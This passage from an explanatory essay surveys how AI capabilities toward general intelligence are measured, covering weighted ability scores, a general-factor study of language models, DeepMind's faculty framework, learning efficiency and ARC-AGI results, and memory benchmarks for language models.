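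The coherence score also gives strange results for people. A deaf adult with full marks in the nine other abilities would score 90% on the ordinary average but less than 40% on Fourati's measure, which treats every zero alike. The lower score understates this person's general intelligence. Deaf people can read, sign and learn almost any job, so hearing is not a bottleneck for them in the way that forgetting everything after each conversation might be.

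For GPT-5, the coherence score depends mostly on long-term memory storage. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on storage and is otherwise unchanged. The ordinary average would rise by three points, while the coherence score would, by my calculation from the formula, more than double to roughly 55%.

This makes it a poor measure of gradual progress, because it would barely move while other abilities improved and then jump when the zero score rose.

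The choice of tests can matter more than the formula. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 public benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, charts, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro got 67%, close to its ordinary average of 72%. None of those benchmarks tested whether the model could remember anything from an earlier session, so no zero pulled the result down. Fourati acknowledges that such a score covers only the abilities on the list.

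### Whether one ability predicts the others

The weight given to each ability would matter much less if abilities rose and fell together. A forecaster could then infer the rest from one good test, such as a test of reasoning. This works to some extent in people, whose scores on reasoning tests strongly predict their scores on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it may not work in AI.

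Ilić and Gignac looked for such a pattern in models. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. To exclude the many near-copies, they removed models with very similar results, then models with similar names and the same number of weights. They compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

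Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the average in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The test most closely tied to this factor was a mathematics test.

Part of the difference from people may come from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher, and a model doesn't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also rather alike, and none covered spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or acquired expertise.

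A general factor would show that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, but not why. Better models may process information more efficiently in general, as Ilić and Gignac suggest. Or the cause may be that developers train most models on similar text from the internet, which contains algebra, history and medicine. A model with more training, or more weights to store what it learned, would then be better at all three, even if the three subjects draw on no common ability.

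Differences in training alone could produce correlations about as strong as those the study found. Suppose the amount of training explains three-quarters of the variation between models on every test, and the remaining quarter is unrelated from one test to the next. Any two tests will then correlate at 0.75, almost exactly the study's result. The three-quarters is hypothetical, but size does play a part. The number of weights in a model correlated with the general factor at 0.54, and most of the gain came among the smaller models. Some of the 591 models may also have been differently named versions of the same original, which would make their strengths and weaknesses look more alike than those of independently built models.

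The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a common ability produces the correlations, a model that gets much better at mathematics should also get better at most other things. If shared training produces them, the correlations should weaken once developers train heavily on one kind of problem, as they now do with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The GPT-5 scores fit the second explanation better, because reasoning rose from zero to seven points out of ten while storage stayed at zero and retrieval at four.

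None of the study's 12 tests measured whether a model retains anything between sessions, the ability on which GPT-5 scored lowest. If every model had scored zero on such a test, the scores could not have correlated with anything else, because they would not have varied. Models can therefore show a strong general factor across the abilities they have while all lacking another ability.

### Profiles in place of a total

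Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, avoids the weighting problem by not producing a total score. It divides the mind into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

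This list would probably make GPT-5 look weaker than the earlier one did. Mathematics and reading no longer have their own entries, so GPT-5 would lose two of its perfect scores. Learning and memory are separate faculties, and a model that retains nothing from experience might do badly on both. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

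Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The test questions would stay secret so that developers could not train on them, and an independent party would check both the tasks and the results. The evaluator would report a profile showing, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues have not published such a profile for any real model, and the three in their paper are hypothetical.

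Percentiles solve one problem with the 57% figure, since they show how actual people did. They can still mislead when read together. Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties, though a system that did so may sound like an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. If scores follow a normal distribution and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human tests, the proportion is one in 11. So a machine could fall short of this standard and still have a more even profile than most adults.

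The framework also needs tests that do not yet exist. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues identified the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. To fill them, Google DeepMind ran a month-long contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Lothian (2026), who entered the executive-functions category, writes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* that the contest was based on the premise that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

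One of the winners in that category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games described in zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started.

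The battle games resemble Pokémon. Each side has three creatures, and the player must discover which creatures are effective against which. In one game, the model Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13. When the rules then reversed, it needed to explore again but stopped instead. Five people who tried the games found them trivial.

zxsimon also considered betting games as a test of metacognition. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and passing costs nothing, a player who wants to maximise expected winnings should answer only when more than 75% confident. The bets would show whether a model acts on its confidence, which a number it reports when asked may not.

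Turn Bench's creator, zxsimon, has also made the most detailed criticism of it. zxsimon points out that scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on ability, and that nobody has shown that success in these games carries over to real work. The games also fall short of the framework's standards. Five testers are far from a representative sample of adults, and the battle games do not isolate one faculty, since zxsimon attributes Qwen's failure to both poor working memory and a lack of flexibility. Still, the games showed that a model can describe its mistake accurately and keep making it, which a test that only asked for the description would have missed.

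### Whether human categories fit machines

Both lists come from research on people, and a machine's abilities may not divide along the same lines. Ilić and Gignac's results give some reason to think so. They expected the 12 tests to form four groups matching broad abilities in the human theory, but the statistical model with those groups produced impossible values, so they abandoned it. They had classed HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, as reasoning. Its scores correlated at only 0.45 with another reasoning test, on elementary mathematics, but at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading. Perhaps they put some tests in the wrong groups. But if researchers cannot tell from a test's content which human ability it measures in a model, labeling the test with a human ability does not help a forecaster much.

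Memory is a clearer example. Psychologists separate short-term from long-term memory partly because human brains handle them differently. Hendrycks and colleagues score the two separately. Burnell and colleagues drop the division because the human mechanisms may not apply to machines, and assess only how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. Models also have abilities with no close human equivalent. They take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

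Burnell and colleagues accept much of the objection. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to AI, and they expect to revise the list as machines develop new abilities. Their main reply is that the framework concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A machine need not remember the way a brain does, as long as it can later use what it was told. If it lags behind people in any of the ten faculties, it does not match the generality of human intelligence.

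That reply works for the first of the three questions, because people are the standard of comparison by definition, but it is a weaker defence of the tests. Psychologists trust a short test of planning because people who do well on it also tend to plan well elsewhere, and decades of research support many such links. zxsimon notes that little comparable research exists for language models, and Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical tasks.

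Until they do, low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot recall a story from two days earlier plainly lacks something that people have. A high score may only reflect practice on similar tasks. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues measure adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. GPT-5 got no points for this. A later model might pass after practising on thousands of similar puzzles and still not notice that a client's priorities had changed halfway through a project.

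## Learning from few examples

Learning efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of data or experience. A model that passes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test only after thousands of similar puzzles is a much less efficient learner than a person who passes it without practice. The language models of late 2026 learn efficiently in some situations and very inefficiently in others. This makes the evidence more mixed than many people suggest when they cite the models' need for data as a reason to expect AGI to be far off.

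### Four kinds of learning efficiency

Pretraining efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token of its training text, is low. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

In-context efficiency is how few examples a model needs in its context window to do a new task. Models are often good at this. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, a leading model often learns an invented notation from a single example and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once.

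Trial-and-error efficiency is how few attempts a model needs to learn a task through reinforcement learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts a student, who may practise a textbook problem once or twice, with a model that makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described one cause to Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. In the simplest method, a model may take thousands of steps before a checker grades its solution, and the training program applies that one grade to every step. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for the end of the game. A pass or fail grade also carries at most one bit of information, and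 averages only about 0.01 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

Exploration efficiency is how few actions a system needs to find out how an unfamiliar environment works when nobody supplies instructions or examples.

A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, builds a model of each Atari game and practises inside it, so it needs only about two hours of real play. The LessWrong post reports that it beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. But in Private Eye, where the player has to search for rare rewards, it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. Language models have a different imbalance, because they learn efficiently in context only after very inefficient pretraining. They can learn a notation from one example largely because pretraining has already exposed them to so many others.

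### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet tried to account for that earlier preparation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a program any level of skill at a known task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th.

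Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Roughly, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in some chosen range. Priors are the share of a solution that the system already has when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing. The formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a learner that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit.

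Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so that rule fails. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the point correctly.

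Suppose a new human assistant and a language model learn to write reports for one client and end up equally good. In this invented example, generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.3 for both, but the assistant needs 0.2 units of experience and the model needs 1.7. With value and skill set to 1, the assistant scores 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 1, and the model scores 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 1.7), or 0.25. If the developer had trained the model on this client's reports in advance, there would be almost nothing left to generalise, and the model's score would fall towards zero even if its reports were perfect.

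Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A fair comparison should use tasks that neither the person nor the machine has practised, and should rely only on knowledge that both have from the start. Chollet suggests four kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, concerning objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

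### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a solver learns from few examples. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of coloured-grid puzzles, and the second set has harder rules. Each example is a pair of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. A member of the public usually misses some of the puzzles in either set, but nearly every puzzle can be solved by someone in a small group.

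ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

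When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored below 1% on it, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
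| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, can usually infer a rule from examples someone else has chosen, but it fails almost completely when it has to find the evidence itself. GPT-5.6 had the same weakness in July.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make.

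Astra's score depended heavily on the scaffold. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. With another that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long sessions, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. So the games also test whether a system can keep track of what it has found out. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

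The implications of these scores for learning in general are less clear. Actions in the game are only part of what Chollet's formula counts as experience and priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and a model pretrained on trillions of tokens surely has them. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind these scores, but it has released similar ones, and a developer can build thousands more to train a model on. A rise from 8% to nearly 100% in under two months could come from such practice or from a real improvement in exploring. ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play roughly as efficiently as people. This pattern would produce a sudden jump in scores whether the cause was practice or better exploring.

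ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not claim that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the work of Patel's video editor, where the boss's wishes may change and nobody says when a cut is good enough. Still, a claim made in 2025 that language models could not explore an unfamiliar environment as efficiently as people no longer holds, at least for small, closed environments.

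### A child's words and a model's tokens

Pretraining efficiency looks much worse. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, 2026), or about 150,000 for every word the child hears. Patel's comparison runs to adulthood and assumes about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day hears about 210 million words in 18 years, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

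These ratios leave out everything a child sees, hears or touches apart from words. Including it changes the answer enormously.

| What counts as the person's data | Person | Model | Model's data ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by age 13 | 100 million words | 15 trillion tokens | 150,000 |
| Words by adulthood | 200 million tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| All the senses by adulthood | 100 billion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 1,000 |
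| Signals from the eyes by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1/15 |

The middle rows use round numbers within Patel's ranges. The last row comes from the LessWrong post, which assumes that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second for 200 million waking seconds. The post compares this with a text collection of 40 trillion tokens at four bits each. The two estimates that include vision differ by a factor of 15,000, mainly because they treat redundant input differently, such as what a child sees when looking at the same wall for ten minutes.

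Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, both reply that people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory input. If that input explained why people learn so quickly, blind people should learn far more slowly, and they don't. This is a strong argument against vision as the explanation, but touch, movement and the freedom to choose what to investigate may still make a child's data more useful than text.

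Some people also count evolution as part of a child's training, a kind of pretraining that took hundreds of millions of years. But the genome has little room to store the results. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer-science site, puts the human genome at about 700 megabytes, while even a small version of Llama 3.1 takes about 12 gigabytes. The genome might hold a good learning method and a set of drives such as curiosity, but it has no room for anything like a trained model's weights. Sutskever thinks evolution may well explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, but he doubts that it explains their ability in mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for.

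But inherited and early-learned assumptions do matter. The LessWrong post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who changed the appearance of objects in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognize the ladders, keys and monsters. People took over 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the original. Someone who seems to learn a game in two minutes is mostly applying what they already know.

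Dividing one data total by another also leaves out what the data is used for. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. The main grammar test measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In the first contest, held in 2023, the winning model was right 85% of the time, compared with 84% for Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The best entries came within about 3% of human performance. Models can therefore learn grammar from far less than trillions of tokens, and much of the rest of a large model's data covers law, medicine, programming and other subjects that few 13-year-olds know.

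However, the winner went through its text more than 450 times, which is not how a child learns. The organisers have allowed no more than ten passes since the third contest, and Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that models trained on child-sized data still generally fall short of people on grammar. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects. Sorting it by hand from easy to hard did not reliably help either, so the order of the training text is probably not the main reason the models fall short.

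### Better learners or better data

If models were becoming better learners, those with newer designs should learn more from the same text. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. With a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, six years of better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

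A budget of 10¹⁹ operations is tiny. By the usual rules of thumb, it is enough to train a model with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens, and the largest Llama 3 model used more than three million times as much. Small models have little room to store what they learn, so removing junk from their training text helps them greatly. Patel and Han suspect that it helps large models less. They also point out that many design improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure. The study shows that better data was the larger source of progress for small models on easy questions, but it does not cover reinforcement learning.

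The result also concerns compute efficiency, which is how much calculation a system needs to reach a given score and can fall as learning efficiency rises. The LessWrong post describes a method in which a model writes new documents based on related pairs in its existing text, then trains on those too. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, but it took extra computation. Developers have usually had plenty of text and too few chips, so they have had little reason to use more computation to save text. A cleaner dataset may also produce a better model without improving the learner itself. Patel and Han's figures therefore fit Patel's view that models have improved mainly through more and better data, but they do not measure how efficiently any model learns from a fixed amount of data.

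### Does inefficient learning mean that AGI is far off?

The argument that language models' need for many examples shows artificial general intelligence is far off has four premises: models learn much less efficiently than people, a general intelligence must learn about as efficiently as a person, larger models will not close the gap, and nobody is close to a method that would.

The data totals are weak evidence that models learn less efficiently, because the ratio depends so much on what one counts. Patel has a better argument, based on what happens after pretraining. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet developers still hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. Sutskever made a related claim in 2025, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to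 a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever also described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against the broadest version of the claim that models generalize worse than people, but they provide little evidence about whether skill at one kind of office work carries over to another.

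On the second premise, *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a system that is bad at learning is narrow by definition, whatever else it can do. As with lifelong learning, this argument is right if AGI must match a person at every mental task, but a slow learner might still be able to do most existing jobs.

On larger models, Patel appeals to a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to predict a model's loss from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

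loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term, so even an infinitely large model would still need data to reduce the last one. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation optimally between weights and data, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last. Removing the middle term entirely would let the last term grow by a factor of 1.82 without changing the loss, and the data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel puts the reduction at roughly tenfold, which is far from enough.

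But Patel and Han note that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data for their size as the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Starting from such a model, the same calculation gives a saving of about 140 times. That would cover a good part of a gap of 1,000, but it still would not close a gap of 150,000. The calculation also assumes an infinitely large model, which nobody can build, and the formula may not hold so far from the models used to fit it.

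The remaining premise, that no better method is close, is the hardest to assess. The LessWrong post argues that most of the pieces already exist, such as programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it, and that the main work is to combine and enlarge them. Byrnes answers that if a known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years playing games, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, someone would have built it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author concedes that a few ideas are missing but blames much of the difficulty on the small computers that fit in a car, and gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even if that is right, two years is several hundred times as long as a teenager's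 lessons. Byrnes's example is good evidence that something is missing today, but it gives little idea of how long it will take to find.

One reply is that this inefficiency matters less for jobs, because a developer can pay to train a model once and then run as many copies as customers want, while a person's training benefits only one person. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that teaching a model a skill costs $200 million. The training costs 20 cents per use if the copies use that skill a billion times, but $200,000 per use if only one firm needs it, a thousand times. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks and thinks AI companies' revenues support it.

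Buying data works less well where there is little to buy. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes a shortage of data from poor quality and from gaps in coverage, such as a lack of records of how people operate the machines in a factory. More text of the usual kind would not fill such a gap. Forethought expects data bottlenecks to slow rapid AI progress but not prevent it. Patel thinks that even software engineers deal every day with problems far from anything in the training data, and would bet that demand for software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

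Trial and error also fails when a task allows only one or a few attempts. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times, but a company gets one chance to negotiate a particular merger, and a video editor cannot send the boss a thousand cuts of the same interview. Simulation helps when the developer knows the rules well enough to write them down, but developers rarely know a boss's taste that well. Without a simulation, a model editing video has to learn efficiently in context from perhaps 20 past edits and the comments on them. It may do this quite well if these are in its context window when it starts work.

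## Memory within and between conversations

The 20 past edits will be in the model's context window only if the scaffold has stored them and can find them again. That takes memory, which Burnell and colleagues define as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. They treat learning as acquiring the knowledge or skill in the first place. Suppose a user explains that the financial year starts in July. If the model still uses January in the next table, although it recalls older facts well, it has failed to learn. If it uses July on Monday and January again on Tuesday, it learned the fact and then lost it, which is a failure of memory. Burnell and colleagues accept that the two are often hard to separate in a test.

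### Five kinds of memory and where a model keeps them

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, as when adding two numbers without paper. Burnell and colleagues class it with the executive functions because it requires attention and sometimes reasoning as well as memory. A language model relies mostly on its context window for this. To compute each new token, the model weighs the earlier tokens by how relevant they seem. A detail in the window can therefore have too little influence on the answer, particularly if the window contains many similar details.

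Semantic memory covers facts that are not tied to any occasion, such as the capital of France. A model learns these facts in pretraining and stores them in its weights rather than as entries it can look up. When asked a question, it computes which answer is most probable, and this is usually the right one. For a rare fact, the most probable answer may be a wrong name or date that fits the sentence, and the model will state it just as fluently.

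Episodic memory is memory of particular events. The scaffold has to supply it by saving notes or whole transcripts. A common method is to cut these into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks something, the software fetches the passages closest to the question and pastes them into the context window. This works well for "What did we decide about the logo?" but badly when the useful passage doesn't resemble the question. For example, a request for a restaurant on Saturday may not bring back a remark from March that the user's sister can't eat shellfish.

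Procedural memory is memory of how to do things. A model's skill at programming is in its weights, but it can follow a new procedure after deployment if the scaffold stores written instructions for it to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample tasks for long-term storage include formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, and a page of instructions might be enough for that. Instructions would help much less with judging when an interview has started to drag, since few editors could write down how they do it.

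Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when next at the shop. A language model computes nothing between requests, so it can't carry out a task on Friday unless the surrounding software keeps a timer and starts the model. Intentions that depend on an event are harder. A model can follow the instruction "When the client next mentions the lease, ask about the deposit" only if the instruction is in its context window when the client mentions the lease, or the software retrieves it then.

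Burnell and colleagues also count forgetting as part of a good memory, because outdated information gets in the way. For example, a note that the user is in Singapore is useful during a week-long trip, but after the user leaves, it leads the model to suggest restaurants in the wrong city.

### How well models use a long context window

One widely used test hides the same request eight times in a long conversation, each time with a different reply. The model has to reproduce one of those replies, such as the fifth. In March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens in its context window, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of about half a million to a million tokens. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3% in that range and 100% on conversations half as long.

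This is a large change from 2025, when Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a string of repeated words. Chroma sells software for retrieving stored text, so it had a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, but the low scores of early 2026 suggest it was right about the models of the time.

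Models can find a passage in a long text more easily than they can use it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. Several leading models did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the difficulty rose. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which asks about long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 out of 100 with the whole thread in its context window. Prompting it to reason step by step raised the average to 66.7, so part of the problem was probably working out what the thread meant. Both tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

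Even a context window that a model used perfectly would hold far less than a person takes in over a working life. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or a little over three weeks of listening at the 32,000 words a day that Patel's estimate implies. Rereading that much text is also expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, so each question asked with a full window costs about $10, unless the text qualifies for the separate rates for recently processed input.

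### Tests of memory across sessions

A test that fits entirely in a model's context window does not show whether a system can decide what to save and find it again later. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) draws this distinction and describes several tests designed to measure that ability. LongMemEval gives the system a history of about 115,000 tokens from many conversations and asks it to extract facts, combine them across sessions, put events in order, and use the latest version of a fact that has changed. Some questions cannot be answered from the history, and the system should say so. BEAM extends the history to 10 million tokens, far more than fits in a million-token window.

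The best systems have nearly solved LongMemEval. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% accuracy for a memory system that can work with many models. The error rate was more than two-fifths lower with the best of the eight models tested (4.4%) than with the weakest (7.8%), so the paper goes too far in concluding that the memory system determines the quality and the model does not. The test is also easy by current standards, since a million-token window could hold the entire history eight times over.

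*DyadMem* (2026) reports much weaker results, largely because it requires the models to store memories themselves. It tested 20 models on saving, updating and finding memories, and on answering questions. When the test supplied the right memories, the models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to manage the memories themselves, the four proprietary models averaged 57.4% and the 16 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 47.7%.

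Most of the failures occurred while the models were saving and updating memories, before anyone asked a question. The open-weight models saved only 15.1% of what they should have, and almost half of what they did save was wrong or unnecessary. When updating memories, the proprietary models averaged 24.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken changes, even when they started from a correct set. The models were better at searching their memories. The leading ones ranked a relevant memory first for 85 to 89% of questions, but they found less than 63% of all the relevant memories. At that rate, they will often give a wrong answer when a question depends on three old remarks.

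Consumer products have improved quickly from a low base. ChatGPT's original memory, from April 2024, mostly saved what users told it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares it to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The current version runs in the background, combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in the last year. The score for respecting users' preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, which is still below what people would expect of a human assistant.

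Most of these tests grade answers, and a system can give the right answer without acting on it. *When Does Memory Help?* therefore grades what an agent does, which is closer to what an employer means by remembering. For example, an agent would fail if it could recite a customer's new address but sent the parcel to the old one.

Memories can be stored in parameters as well as in text. *RPMem* (2026) stores what it learns about a user this way, in numbers of the same sort as a model's weights. On two parts of PersonaMem-v2, a test of whether a system keeps track of a user's preferences, it scored 11 and 13 percentage points higher than putting the full history in the context window. So a model can do worse with every past conversation in its window than with a good digest of them. However, RPMem's overall accuracy on the test was only 40%.

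### Whether notes and tools count as memory

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories. They call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a missing faculty. They argue that a long window takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They think retrieval hides the model's inability to reliably recall what is in its weights and its lack of a lasting memory of its own experience. They worry that people who mistake these workarounds for long-term memory will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

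Some of this has dated since October 2025. Attention is much less of a problem now that Astra can pick one reply out of eight near-duplicates among a million tokens. Scaffolds have also got better at long tasks. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, now lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out, instead of relying on the kind of summary that led Claude Code to undo Patel's optimisation. The *DyadMem* results suggest that the point about experience has held up better.

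Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they point out that the human brain also has separate parts with different functions. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice matters. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the 62.7% came from a standard scaffold used for every company's models, and the near-perfect score from a scaffold specific to OpenAI. The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, but comparisons between models should use the lower one.

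The model still matters even with a good scaffold, because it has to write useful notes. Anthropic had two models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without files that persisted between attempts. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing the whole system can change what a test measures. A test of historical knowledge, for example, measures the ability to search if it allows internet search. They propose giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't measure memory.

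### The man with the notebook

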